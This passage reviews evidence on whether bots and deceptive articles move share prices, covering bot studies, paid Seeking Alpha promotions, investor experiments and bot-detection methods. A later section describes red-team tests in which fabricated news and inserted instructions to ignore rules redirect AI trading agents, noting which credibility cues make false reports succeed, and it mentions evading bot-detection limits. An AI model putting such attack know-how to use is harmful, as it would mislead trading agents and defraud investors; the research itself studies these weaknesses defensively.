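This check rules out the day's London trading as the cause of the tweets. It doesn't rule out a common cause, because British companies often publish results at 7 am. A bot can post the headline at 7:01, and investors can trade on the same results an hour later. Some of the companies' shares also trade in New York after London closes, so bots could be responding to price moves there.

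The researchers also tested the link using forecasts of the next day's volatility. They argue that this reduces the risk of mistaking an effect of volatility on tweets for an effect of tweets on volatility. But the models calculate each forecast partly from the current day's price move. If bots posted because the price moved sharply that day, the forecast would also rise, and the number of tweets would still appear to predict it. The link remained when the researchers used only tweets from before the market opened, which avoids this problem but leaves overnight news as a possible cause.

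In a footnote, Fan and colleagues reply that reverse causation is not very plausible because bot owners have little incentive simply to react to the market. They add that bots that do react make market conditions worse. The first claim is doubtful, given automated price feeds, accounts that earn money from attention, and the evidence that bots post more about falling US stocks. The second claim assumes that the bots' reaction affects the market, which the study was meant to test.

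### Tesla's share price after new bots appeared

Smith Brain Trust reports that Kirsch and Chowdhury tracked 186 Twitter bots that posted about Tesla and found that the company's shares rose by more than 1.4 percent in the week after each account was created. If creating an account marked the start of a promotional campaign, the rises could suggest that bots helped push the price up.

But Tesla's shares rose roughly 200-fold over the period. They went on sale at $17 in June 2010, equivalent to $3.40 after a 2020 share split, and ended 2020 at about $706. Over 550 weeks, that is a compound gain of almost 1 percent a week, so a typical week's gain accounts for most of the 1.4 percent.

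Tesla's share price rose more than eightfold in 2020, so if many of the bots joined that year, large gains after the accounts were created would be normal. A fair test would compare the weeks after each account was created with other weeks from the same period, and adjust for stock-market movements and news about Tesla. Accounts created in the same week shouldn't count as independent pieces of evidence.

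An account's creation date is also a poor guide to when it could have influenced anyone, because a new account has no followers and may not post for months. Excitement about Tesla might have led people to create bots while investors were already buying the shares. Kirsch said that the relationship was not yet causal and that tweets could move a stock only by "activating pathways that get to traders". He and Chowdhury suggest that the bots may have protected Tesla from critics and relieved downward pressure on its share price, but a price rise after new accounts appeared doesn't test that idea.

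### Bots that repost companies' earnings

Chen's thesis on bots and companies' earnings posts covers 8,779 tweets by 982 US companies between 2008 and 2022. About one in eight of these tweets received a repost, quote or reply from at least one bot. Chen classed an account as a bot if Botometer gave it a score of at least 3 out of 5. One of these accounts described itself as automated, and another repeatedly reposted messages from a single drug company.

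Chen estimated the bots' reach as the logarithm of the sum of their follower and following counts. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure was associated with an abnormal return 0.26 percentage points higher over three days, starting with the day of the tweet. Over the next four trading days, the return was 0.10 points lower. Three-day returns in the sample had a standard deviation of 8.8 percent, so bots explained very little of how prices moved.

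The reach measure is crude, because the accounts that a bot follows don't necessarily see its posts. When bots interacted with a tweet, their followers and the accounts they followed typically totalled about 1,900. That level of reach was associated with a return about 0.75 percentage points higher than with no bots. Under the square-root rule, raising a stock with 3 percent daily volatility by that much takes extra buying equal to about 6 percent of normal daily turnover. If turnover is $10 million, each of those 1,900 accounts would have to buy about $330 of shares.

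That seems unlikely, although a bot's repost could reach more people through Twitter's recommendations. Bots may instead have interacted with tweets that were already popular, or with tweets about shares that were already rising. Chen doesn't describe a time limit for counting interactions with each tweet, so some may have come after the price moved. The analysis also excluded about 28 percent of the accounts that interacted with the original set of tweets, because they had no Botometer score. If Twitter had already deleted many of these accounts, they could include a large number of bots.

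Chen attributes the rise and reversal to bots amplifying flattering presentations of weak results. In November 2016, for example, U.S. Steel announced its best quarterly results since 2014, although they fell short of analysts' forecasts. Chen compared the tone of each tweet with how far the earnings beat or missed forecasts. The rise and reversal were significant only when the tone was unusually favourable for the results.

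A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Based on the published figures, the gap between their initial price effects is about 1.6 times its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty). Researchers usually look for about 2. The pattern fits Chen's explanation, but the evidence that the groups differ is fairly weak.

In records of small investors' trades, a one-standard-deviation increase in bot reach was associated with about nine more purchases relative to sales for every 1,000 trades on the day after the tweet. On the day of the tweet, the association was significant for the first three hours and then faded. This pattern is consistent with people buying the shares soon after seeing a tweet that bots had promoted.

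However, small investors kept buying more than usual for the whole week, even while the price was falling back. The link between bot activity and their buying barely changed from day to day, which could mean that bots tended to interact with companies that small investors were already buying. Chen controlled for industry, quarter and several company characteristics, but not for every lasting difference between companies. Comparing purchases before and after each tweet would help separate a response to bots from a company's usual popularity.

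Chen also tried to test whether bots caused the price reversals by using a change that did not depend on any one company's share price. Around the start of 2019, Twitter removed many suspicious accounts and restricted automated access. If bots had been causing the reversals, the reversals should have shrunk at the companies most exposed to bots. Chen found that reversals at highly exposed companies shrank by about 1 percentage point relative to those at other companies.

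This test is weaker than it sounds because Chen measured exposure by all earlier reposts, quotes and replies, including those from people. The exposed companies may simply have been the most popular ones. The estimated change is also surprisingly large. Before the crackdown, exposed companies had reversals about 0.4 points larger than the others, after allowing for company characteristics. Afterwards, their reversals were about 0.6 points smaller. Removing the effect of bots should only have closed the gap, so its change in direction suggests that chance or some other change also contributed.

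Interactions by people, by contrast, were associated with higher initial returns and no significant reversal. People were also more likely than bots to add a comment more negative than the company's own tweet. Chen concludes that people helped correct the companies' favourable framing while bots mostly repeated it. Another possibility is that people paid more attention to companies with genuinely good news, since the link between human interactions and returns was significant only when earnings beat forecasts.

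Chen reports that Campbell (2025) found a stronger market response to tweets by bots than to tweets by people, which would contradict the British results. The 2025 study of CAPTCHA breakdowns found that investors disagreed more when bots were more active, which fits the higher volume and volatility in the British data. A CAPTCHA breakdown is also less likely than a surge in tweets to be a response to company news.

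## Price effects of articles proven to be false

Studies of bot posts can't easily separate the effect of a post from the effect of genuine company news. Articles that investigators have exposed as deceptive avoid part of this problem, because investors who trade on an invented claim can't be responding to true news in it. The main evidence concerns paid stock promotion on Seeking Alpha and similar websites. These articles were written by people rather than bots, so they can help show whether false claims move prices, but not whether automation adds to the effect.

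### The paid articles

A public relations firm offered Rick Pearson, a regular contributor to Seeking Alpha, money to promote certain stocks without disclosing the payment. He went undercover instead, collected more than 100 paid articles by other writers, and took the evidence to the SEC. In April 2017 the SEC brought civil fraud charges against 27 companies and individuals over such schemes. According to Kiplinger's *Beware Fake Stock News*, the SEC alleged that public companies had used intermediaries to pay for bullish articles. More than 250 of these articles falsely stated that the companies had not paid the writers.

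Kogan and colleagues obtained 111 articles from Pearson and matched another 60 from the SEC's investigation to companies on US exchanges. This gave them 171 articles by 20 authors about 47 companies. For comparison, they collected 334 articles by the same authors that showed no sign of payment or falsehood.

The study classified an article as fake if its author hid a payment and meant to deceive, whether or not its predictions later came true. Some of the claims were plainly false. In September 2013, an article promoted Biozone's drug-delivery technology. According to the SEC, the company had abandoned its work on an injectable drug more than a year earlier. About 1,100 Biozone shares traded the day before the article and more than 4.5 million the day after.

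Other paid articles mixed accurate facts with optimism. One from February 2014 about Galena Biopharma, a small drug company, gave the company's cash balance and described a real acquisition before forecasting large sales. Even when an article is proven deceptive, readers could have been responding to its accurate parts.

Galena paid for at least 12 such articles, according to a shareholder lawsuit. Its share price rose from about $2 in summer 2013 to more than $7 in January 2014. During the rise the company raised $32.6 million by selling new shares, and seven insiders then sold more than $16 million of their own shares in less than a month. The price fell sharply as news of the insider sales came out.

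### Detecting deceptive language

Kogan and colleagues studied more than 171 articles using a program that counts words in different categories and gives each text an authenticity score from 0 to 100. The program draws on research suggesting that liars say "I" less often, give fewer details of time and place, and use more words such as "could". The proven fakes scored 19 on average, and the comparison articles scored 33.

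The researchers converted each score into a probability with Bayes' rule:

P(fake | score) = P(score | fake) × P(fake) ÷ P(score)

The program flagged an article as fake if this probability was above 20 percent. It flagged 18 of the 505 test articles, and 17 of those were fake. It missed the other 154 fake articles.

The program's flags would be much less reliable on the websites as a whole than in the test, because fakes are rarer there. The researchers estimate that 2.8 percent of Seeking Alpha articles are fake. At the error rates in the test, the program would flag about 28 of the 280 fakes in every 10,000 articles, along with about 29 of the 9,720 honest ones, so only about half of the flagged articles would be fake. This is close to the researchers' own figure for the articles they flagged on Seeking Alpha, which had an average probability of 45 percent of being fake.

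The program judges only an article's style and, unlike automated fact-checking, never compares its claims with evidence. The results for flagged articles therefore cover all suspiciously written articles, not just false ones. Many of these articles are honest, and including them could hide a real price effect of the false ones.

### Trading and prices after the fakes

Kogan and colleagues compared each stock's trading volume over three days, starting with the day of publication, with its usual volume. They adjusted for recent filings, press releases and the previous day's trading. An article of any kind was associated with about 37 percent more trading, and a proven fake with about another 50 percent. These percentages are log approximations, and the exact conversions are 46 and 65 percent. Volatility over the three days was about 40 percent higher after fakes than after other articles.

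The researchers report that these effects were strongest at companies with many small investors, but their tables give little support for this among the articles proven to be false. The difference in trading volume could easily be due to chance, and volatility rose less at companies with more small investors.

Prices moved much more slowly than they did after the AP hoax. According to the introduction to the 2019 draft, shares in the smallest companies rose by an average of 8 percent over six months, lost the whole gain within a year and ended 2.5 percent down. A later part of the draft gives a rise of 13 percent after about 60 trading days and a final loss of 5 percent, with no explanation for the difference. In the version published in 2023, Kogan and colleagues still conclude that the fraudulent articles raised prices.

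None of the proven fakes concerned a large company, so the finding that large companies showed no price effect comes from the flagged articles. The smallest companies' share prices rose by about 5 percent over the 100 trading days after a flagged article, but lost that gain by the end of the year.

A rise that lasts for months is hard to attribute to one article. Galena's promoters published repeatedly, so the price may have responded to the whole campaign. Industry trends could also have contributed. About 82 percent of the proven fakes concerned healthcare companies, versus 17 percent of the comparison articles. The researchers compared each stock with others of similar size, valuation and past returns, but did not match them by industry. Biotechnology shares boomed in 2013 and fell sharply in spring 2014, which could have produced part of the rise and reversal.

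The later fall could also reflect poor business results. Small companies covered in flagged articles tended to report worse earnings soon afterwards, which could have pushed their shares down even if nobody had discovered the deception.

### Reactions to false and honest articles

In *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* (2021), Clarke, Chen, Du and Hu compared fake articles from the SEC's 2017 crackdown with a control sample of legitimate ones. The fake articles attracted more attention, but trading volume rose less and prices reacted less after them. The researchers conclude that the market appears to price fake news correctly. However, even a smaller reaction could mean that some investors were fooled.

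In Advisor Perspectives' *Does Fake News Move the Stock Market* (2018), Robert Huebscher described investors in an earlier version of the study as smart enough to disregard the false information. He also reported that fake articles had more page views and that more people read them to the end. Comments on the fake articles were no more likely to contradict the article than comments in a control sample.

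Clarke and colleagues found no evidence that commenters could detect the fakes, and Seeking Alpha's editors had only a modest ability to do so. Machine learning programs that used the articles' language did better. Kogan and colleagues found that flagged articles attracted fewer objections, with the words "wrong" or "not right" appearing in the comments on 28 percent of them, compared with about 35 percent of other articles. If the market did discount false articles, the scepticism probably came from people who weren't commenting.

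| Study | How it identified fakes | Trading compared with other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Kogan and colleagues, 2019 draft | Evidence from Pearson and the SEC | Higher |
| Kogan and colleagues, 2019 draft | Language program | No difference overall |
| Clarke and colleagues | SEC crackdown | Lower |

The choice of comparison group could explain much of this disagreement. Kogan and colleagues estimated the extra 50 percent by comparing the proven fakes with all other articles on Seeking Alpha and Motley Fool, another investment site. Many of those articles were about larger companies, whose trading volume is harder to change. Among the smallest companies, an article of any kind was associated with about 81 percent more trading, while the equivalent total for a proven fake is about 88 percent (37.6 plus 50.2). Most of the apparent difference could therefore come from the small size of the companies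 that promoters chose.

The researchers checked whether the response to fake articles varied with company size, but did not let the response to honest articles vary with size too. A better comparison would match each fake article with an honest one about a similar company.

Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that the SEC may also have pursued the promotions that moved prices most. Cornell researchers looked for suspicious articles without relying on enforcement cases. According to Institutional Investor's *Secretly Insiders Are Likely Promoting Their Companies on Seeking Alpha*, they found patterns suggesting that insiders published anonymous articles before trading their own company's shares, but the articles barely moved the market.

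### Press releases and filings at the same time

Companies often issued press releases and regulatory filings around the time of the paid articles, so investors may have been trading on those announcements instead. When Kogan and colleagues adjusted for recent announcements and the previous day's trading, the estimated response to an article of any kind fell from 86 to 37 percent. The estimate of an extra 50 percent for proven fakes includes the same adjustment.

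The adjustment may still miss some of the effect of company news. It treats all press releases alike, although promoters would probably publish articles on days with exciting ones. It also covers announcements only up to the day of the article, while the measure of trading runs for two more days. If a company issued a press release the next morning, the resulting trades would count as a response to the article.

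Flagged articles were more common in weeks when small and medium-sized companies issued press releases or filings. Kogan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of coordinated promotion. They also found that insiders at small companies tended to buy shares around the same time. But honest writers also publish more when there is news. The test compared weeks when most articles were flagged to all other weeks, including those with no articles, so it can't show that fake articles followed company news more closely than honest ones did.

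The February 2014 Galena article appeared soon after the company announced an acquisition, and it mentioned that the shares had already risen on the news. Exact publication times would help isolate the article's effect, as they did for the fake Muddy Waters tweets. Daily data provide good evidence that deceptive articles coincided with heavy trading, but weaker evidence that they caused all of it or moved prices by a particular amount.

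### Companies with opaque accounts

False claims may work better when investors cannot easily check them. In *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2025), accounting researcher Austin Moss says that fake news authors choose "firms that are hard to understand", such as those with complex accounts and few public forecasts.

*The Role of Accounting Information in an Era of Fake News* (Liu and Moss, 2022) tested this by applying the same language-based method to 125,475 Seeking Alpha articles from 2006 to 2018. By this measure, an article was 8 percent less likely to be fake if the company had issued one standard deviation more forecasts, and 10 percent less likely if the company's annual report was one standard deviation more readable.

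Flagged articles also had less effect on companies with clearer reports. A one-standard-deviation increase in the readability of a company's reports was associated with 6 percent less abnormal trading and 23 percent less volatility after a flagged article. Liu and Moss excluded articles published within two days of earnings, company forecasts or major filings, which makes it less likely that other news explains the results. But this part of their analysis covered only flagged articles, and the stocks of companies with clear reports may react less to honest articles too.

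The number of flagged articles peaked the day before earnings announcements, while the number of other articles peaked the day after. Liu and Moss argue that deceptive authors publish when attention is high but before official figures can contradict them. The pattern could also arise because the program relies on style. An honest preview of next week's results may contain more speculation and words like "could" than an article about published figures, so the program might be more likely to flag it.

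In 2018, a false article on Seeking Alpha hurt the share price of Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farmland. The author, using the name Rota Fortunae, alleged that the company may have made up 310 percent of its 2017 earnings and that it risked insolvency. Its shares fell by about 40 percent in a day. The people behind the article had sold the shares short beforehand.

Farmland denied the allegations and sued. Liu and Moss write that it eventually won, but its dispute with the author ended in a 2021 settlement in which he acknowledged that key claims were false. The sudden fall is stronger evidence of a price effect than a gradual six-month rise, but it is only one dramatic case.

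### Lost trust in honest articles

Journalists exposed Galena's paid promotion in February and March 2014, and the company disclosed an SEC investigation on 17 March. Kogan and colleagues compared the six months before February with the six months after March. If the exposure made readers suspicious of the websites, trading should have responded less even to honest articles.

The extra trading associated with an article fell by 4.1 percent overall, or 7.5 percent after further adjustments. It fell by 11.7 percent for large companies, although none of the articles in the SEC's investigation concerned a large company. For the smallest companies, it fell by about 35 percent according to the 2019 draft. In the published version, Kogan and colleagues report that trading volume for small companies fell by 23.5 percent and volatility by 1.3 percent.

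The trading response to articles in the *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Times*, company press releases and SEC filings changed by less than 1 percent for each source, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This supports the idea that investors became warier of the investment websites in particular, rather than less interested in news generally.

The response also fell less for authors with more followers or a longer publishing record, as expected if readers relied more on reputation. The share of articles with comments containing the words "fake" or "fraud" rose slightly, from 6.9 percent to about 7.6 percent.

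Kogan and colleagues say that Motley Fool was not part of the scandal, yet the response to its articles fell by about 33 percent, much more than the 4.1 percent for the two sites combined. If the exposure of paid articles on Seeking Alpha had caused the loss of trust, the response should have fallen more for Seeking Alpha. Motley Fool also merged its network of outside bloggers into its main site in 2014, so a change in what it published may have contributed to the fall.

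The draft reports a larger loss of trust among stocks popular with small investors, but the falls it cites, of 30.3 and 9.5 percent, are for trading on all days. The change in the response to articles was not statistically significant for stocks with either high or low ownership by small investors.

### Applying the results to short automated posts

Unlike most bot posts, Seeking Alpha articles passed an editor's review, presented pages of apparent analysis and appeared under a name with a publishing history. Articles by authors with more followers were also associated with more trading. The size of the price rises after paid articles is therefore a poor guide to how much a new bot account could raise a stock's price.

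*The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter (now X), Stocktwits and Seeking Alpha. Stocks that attracted attention on one platform usually attracted it on the others, but opinions about them differed, which the paper attributes to differences in users and platform design, including limits on post length. A claim that persuades Seeking Alpha's readers might therefore fail to persuade users of X, or the reverse.

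Research on shorter posts also suggests that reach matters. Esade's *Crowd wisdom or rumour mill* describes a study in which heavily tweeted merger rumours distorted prices, especially if influential users tweeted them or they included details such as the bidder's name. Charles River Associates' *Insider Trading Market Manipulation Literature Watch 2025Q4* (2026) summarises work by Cumming and Tran on more than 3,800 small US stocks. They found that social media noise made manipulation more likely to succeed, and that profits rose with the number of followers. These findings do not separate bots from people or false claims from true ones.

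Readers have difficulty spotting deceptive articles, and probably deceptive short posts too, since these give them even less to check. Deceptive posts may also reduce trust, as deceptive articles do. If investors learn that bots dominate the discussion of a stock, they may start to ignore honest posts about it, including accurate warnings about fraud.

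## Controlled experiments on readers of false financial posts

If researchers randomly choose which participants see a false post, neither company news nor bots targeting stocks whose prices are already moving can explain why those participants make different decisions from the rest. However, participants usually trade imaginary shares, so their orders never reach a real market.

### Human investors

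There seems to be little experimental evidence on how people respond to false posts about shares. No experiment appears to have shown investors one false claim repeated by a network of bots and then measured their trades.

The closest experiment is *The relevance and influence of social media posts on investment decisions* (Kuerzinger and Stangor, 2024), conducted in a Düsseldorf laboratory with 259 participants, mostly students. Each started with €1,000 in cash and 100 shares of a fictional company, priced at €10 each. Some saw good financial figures for the company and others saw bad ones. Most also saw 40 tweets written by ChatGPT, which were either mainly positive or mainly negative. Tweets that matched the overall tone generally had more likes and reposts. The table shows the average number of shares participants held after trading.

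| Financial figures | Positive tweets | Negative tweets | No tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 129 | 106 | 137 |
| Bad | 97 | 67 | 75 |

People who saw positive tweets held 23 to 30 more shares than those who saw negative ones, but neither difference was statistically significant on its own. When the figures were good, people who saw no tweets held the most shares, so the positive tweets did not create extra demand.

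Kuerzinger and Stangor found that positive tweets had a significant indirect effect on shareholding. The tweets made the same financial figures look better, and participants who rated the figures more highly held more shares. However, participants rated the figures after trading, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Their rewards also depended on a final price that rose if their group bought, so they may have used the tweets to predict what others would do. Because the company was fictional, the experiment tested tone and apparent popularity rather than falsehood.

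*Short and Synthetically Distort* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio or video made with AI. Small investors reacted more strongly to more realistic fake financial news. Those asked to judge its credibility could recognise the cruder fakes but struggled with the realistic ones.

The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, ran a trial, described in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, in which more than 2,000 people divided an imaginary $10,000 among six offers in a simulated social media feed. They put 22 percent more into scams enhanced with AI than into conventional scams. General advice beforehand reduced investment in fraudulent offers by 10 percent, and a browser warning on suspicious offers reduced it by 31 percent. The scams promoted funds, cryptocurrencies and advice services, so the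 results may not carry over to rumours about a listed company.

According to *SFU professor's research indicates investors can combat "fake news"*, from a Canadian business school, people often keep relying on information after learning that it is false. Samantha Seto and her colleagues found that investors stopped doing this when they had first weighed the pros and cons of an unrelated problem. If such reliance is common in real markets, a denial might not fully restore a price, although prices did recover quickly after the AP hoax.

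### AI agents that trade for customers

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take in information and act on it, for example by placing an order. On 27 May 2026, the US brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to its trading platform (Robinhood, 2026). Each agent trades from a separate account and can spend only the money in it. At first agents could trade only shares.

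The agent may place orders without customers' approval, but they get an alert after each trade and can disconnect it. Robinhood states that it does not supervise or audit the agents. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro among the companies with related services. Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks* reports that FINRA had already flagged autonomous agents as needing new kinds of supervision.

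These agents can interpret a whole post and decide how to respond, unlike older trading programs that score headlines as good or bad. An agent's exposure to false posts depends partly on what its owner lets it read.

### Fabricated news and inserted instructions

The largest test of such an agent is *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026), which covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. The agent received market data and news items and chose to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena then added either fabricated market information or instructions to ignore its rules. The fabricated information changed 62 percent of decisions on average, compared with 14 percent for the instructions.

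A trial counted as a success if the agent chose a different action or number of shares than it did without the added text. About 95 percent of the successes involved a different action. In 150 trials with nothing added, the decision never changed, so random variation can't explain the result. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that adding any block of text might have had some effect. A comparison with harmless news items would have tested this.

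The measure doesn't require the agent to do what an attacker wants. In a separate set of 990 trials, each fabricated report was meant to produce either a purchase or a sale. The decision changed in 543 trials, and in 474 of them, or 48 percent of all trials, the agent took the intended action. In most of the other changes, the agent cancelled a purchase after bad news.

An agent that changes its decision may be acting sensibly, since it had no way to check the report and selling would often be reasonable if a damaging report were true. An agent that ignored all news would score 0 percent on this test but would miss every genuine warning.

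Success rates also varied widely by stock, from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon. The agent's existing plan explains part of this. On average, fabricated information changed 68 percent of decisions when the agent had planned to hold and 48 percent when it had planned to buy.

### Signs of credibility

Wang and Saxena also reworded some of the fabricated reports while keeping the claim the same. One report changed the agent's decision every time until the researchers removed its signs of credibility, such as the attribution to a source, after which it never did. Describing a claim as unconfirmed reduced success by 60 to 80 percent. The agent couldn't check whether a report was true, so it seems to have responded to how believable the report sounded.

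The drop from 100 percent to zero comes from one story about one company, with five runs of each wording, so it may not hold for other claims. Wang and Saxena also cite a 2026 study by Lu and Zhang, who found that false articles shifted AI forecasts by about the same amount whichever publisher the articles named.

People also respond to wording. Wealth Professional's *New study reveals extent of media influence on investor choices* describes an experiment in which 80 people with economics backgrounds read the same facts about stocks in positive or negative language. Positive language led to more optimistic forecasts than negative language.

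Genuine breaking news has the same signs of credibility as false posts, so a filter that blocked every urgent, well-sourced report would also stop real news.

### Larger models and unlabelled posts

The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model from 2024. Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks on five stocks with more capable models. Fabricated information changed 65 percent of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 44 percent of GPT-4o's and 45 percent of those made by GPT-5, a model designed to reason before answering.

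False news reports changed 93 percent of GPT-4o's decisions but only 43 percent of GPT-5's, an improvement that these averages don't show. However, made-up technical indicators changed 60 percent of GPT-5's decisions and none of GPT-4o's. These differences are uncertain because the study used only five stocks and ran each test three times. GPT-5 was also more than a year old by then, so the results are weak evidence about the newest models.

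In most tests, a label marked the fabricated item as adversarial, which gave the agent a reason to distrust it. Wang and Saxena also tested four models from three companies with unlabelled false items placed among real headlines. The false items changed between 46 and 72 percent of decisions. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of decisions changed rose from 0 percent with the label to 46 percent without it. The unlabelled item also appeared first in the feed instead of last, so its position may explain part of the increase. The researchers chose these items because they had worked well on GPT-4o-mini, so a typical false post would probably change fewer decisions.

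In a small test on three stocks, a false report changed every decision even when it appeared among 240 other headlines. But those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the report. Wang and Saxena left tests with contradictory headlines for future work. Such tests matter because large companies usually deny damaging rumours quickly.

### Teams of agents

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with a single agent, using eight stocks and 200 trials each. In the hierarchical arrangement, three analysts reported to an agent that combined their views and passed a summary to a trader. In the debate, three analysts exchanged views for two rounds before the trader decided. The last column compares each team's decision with the one it made on the same news without the false item.

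| Arrangement | Changed from the single agent's normal decision | Changed from the team's own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% | 31% |
| Hierarchical | 9% | 10% |
| Peer debate | 74% | 84% |

The false story appeared in the analysts' or reviewers' output in every trial, even when the trader did not act on it. In the hierarchical team, the trader received a cautious summary that also drew on the other analysts' views. In the debate, repeated discussion made the story look like the consensus view, much as people can mistake repetition for agreement.

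### Experiments that found smaller effects

Na, Wang and colleagues (*Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, 2026) found much less effect from fabricated news. They tested a team of GPT-4.1 agents on Bitcoin and four large technology and car companies over 61 trading days in early 2026. When they replaced 10 percent of the news articles with fabrications, the team switched to selling in 22 percent of the cases where that was the aim, and to buying in 19 percent of the cases where that was the aim. Replacing 80 percent of the articles raised the figure for buying to only 31 percent.

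Their measure was stricter because it counted only the intended decision. This difference can't explain the whole gap, since Wang and Saxena's agent took the intended action in 48 percent of the comparable trials. The team structure, the newer model and the different false stories may explain the rest.

Inserted instructions worked at least as well as fabricated news in this experiment, with success rates of 24 to 30 percent. The comparison is not exact, because the instructions reached the agent that read social media and the fabricated articles reached the one that read news. Still, Wang and Saxena's finding that false news works far better than instructions may not apply to other systems.

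The two studies also differ on which teams are safest. Na and colleagues tested a design in which three analysts report to one decision-maker, which resembles the hierarchical team. It was the most vulnerable of their four designs when averaged over three kinds of attack. Majority voting almost eliminated the effect of fabricated news meant to cause a sale, with a rate of 0.7 percent, but the rate for news meant to cause a purchase was 44 percent. On many days, one of the unaffected analysts would have voted to buy anyway, so misleading one other analyst was enough for a majority.

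*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) altered 16 of an agent's 60 daily decisions by making subtle changes to Bitcoin news. The method also changed the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence, which someone who can only publish posts could not do. Without that step, 14 decisions changed. Giving the agent a summary of past price patterns reduced the number from 16 to 11, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

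### Changed decisions and lost money

An agent can make a different decision without losing money. In the Bitcoin test, its return over the 60 days fell only slightly, from 23.5 to 22.3 percent. Under three other methods of misleading it, which changed fewer decisions, its return rose to between 40 and 53 percent. Na and colleagues found that an attempt to mislead their team with fabricated news added an average of $4 to a $100,000 portfolio. Over such short periods, luck can easily outweigh the effect of a bad decision.

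*TradeTrap* (2025) found a clearer loss for one agent, whose Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) fell from 4.34 to 3.20 because of fabricated news. A second agent that followed a more fixed procedure kept stable returns, although it still based decisions on the false stories.

### From one agent's decision to a market price

None of these tests measured a market price. Wang and Saxena used an agent of about 130 lines of code, and its simulated orders had no effect on the historical prices it traded at. A false post could move a real price through such agents only if they managed enough money and reacted in the same way.

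In the simulation, false good news led an agent with $20,000 to buy about $16,000 of shares. Under the square-root rule, 31,000 such agents buying together would raise the price of a large stock with $5 billion of daily trading and 1.5 percent volatility by about 0.5 percent. If 62 percent of the agents who read the post reacted, about 50,000 would have to read it to cause that rise. For a small stock with $1 million of daily trading and 5 percent volatility, six agents could cause a rise of about 1.5 percent. But the experiments mostly used well-known companies, and agents may rarely follow such small stocks.

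There seems to be no public figure for how much money these agents manage, and Wang and Saxena leave open how many agents it would take to disrupt a market. They argue that agents will often act together because they read the same feeds and rely on a few similar models. Their test of four models partly supports this, but it doesn't show how customers' own agents would behave with different goals, holdings and news sources. Trading style also affected the results in a test on five stocks, where false reports changed 70 percent of an aggressive agent's decisions and 28 percent of a conservative one's.

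Other traders could also recognise the false report and trade against the agents. Simulated markets could help test whether this happens. *TwinMarket* (2025) gave fabricated negative rumours to a simulated community of language-model investors to study how panic spreads. The results of such a simulation depend on how closely its investors resemble the people and programs in a real market.

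## How automated accounts are detected, and how often detection errs

Researchers who study real markets must infer which posts came from bots, and they rarely learn whether they were right, unlike experimenters, who write the false posts themselves. They can look for accounts that post unusually often, resemble known bots, behave like one another or publish text that a language model probably wrote. Every method misclassifies some people as bots and misses some bots. These errors can hide a real effect of bots on share prices or suggest one that doesn't exist.

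### Activity rules

The simplest method is a fixed rule. Researchers choose things that bots tend to do more than people, such as posting very often, repeating the same text or following far more accounts than follow them back, and set a limit for each. They then check an account's public record against these limits, usually to get a yes or no answer. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) describes such rules as the earliest bot-detection method. The study of FTSE 100 companies used one.

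Neela (2025), in *AIMM*, describes a more recent rule, part of a system meant to spot stock manipulation discussed on Reddit:

score = 0.7 (if the account posts more than 10 times a day) + 0.3 (if it uses fewer than 3 forums)

An account counts as a likely bot if it scores above 0.5. Posting more than ten times a day adds 0.7 to the score, while the number of forums can add only 0.3, so the number of forums never changes the result. An account that posts 11 times a day is a likely bot and one that posts nine times a day is not, regardless of how many forums each uses. Neela did not test the rule's accuracy.

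A retired investor who comments all day would exceed a limit on daily posts per account. A bot operator who knows the limit can stay within it by spreading 1,000 daily posts across 100 accounts.

### Scoring one account at a time

Researchers can train a program on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans, instead of setting limits by hand. The program converts each account into a list of measurements and learns which combinations are common among the labelled bots. It then scores new accounts by how closely they resemble those bots. Researchers still have to choose the cut-off score above which an account is flagged as a bot. A higher cut-off wrongly flags fewer people but misses more bots.

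Botometer, developed at Indiana University, was for years the best-known program of this kind, and both the FTSE 100 study and Chen's thesis used it. It combined information about an account's profile, behaviour, connections and post content, as Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. Such a program learns from known bots and can miss new kinds, so its developers have to keep retraining it.

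Cresci et al. cite a 2017 study in which most methods that examined one account at a time failed to detect newer, more sophisticated bots. Twitter's administrators missed almost all of them, and technically skilled people couldn't identify them accurately.

Botometer also depended on fresh data from Twitter. After Twitter ended free access in 2023, the developers turned Botometer into an archive of scores based on data from before June of that year. It can't score accounts created since then, so researchers studying more recent stock discussion need another method.

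### Looking for accounts that behave alike

A single account that reposts stock tips all day may belong to an enthusiast, but hundreds of accounts that do so in the same order are more likely to share a script. Cresci et al. used this idea, in a method called digital DNA, to classify accounts in the largest bursts of stock discussion.

One detection method converts each account's history into a string of letters, for example A for an original post, C for a reply and T for a repost. An account that reposted twice, replied once and then wrote an original post becomes TTCA. The method then uses techniques from genetics to find long sequences that many accounts share. If 500 accounts have the same 300 letters in a row, it classifies them as bots.

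The method can mistake people who only repost for coordinated bots, because their strings would consist entirely of Ts and match perfectly. The bursts consisted mostly of reposts, and the accounts that the method classified as bots reposted very heavily, so some of those accounts could have been run by people. Similar names, joining dates and profile pictures among the accounts are better evidence of a common operator. Cresci et al. did not report an error rate for this sample.

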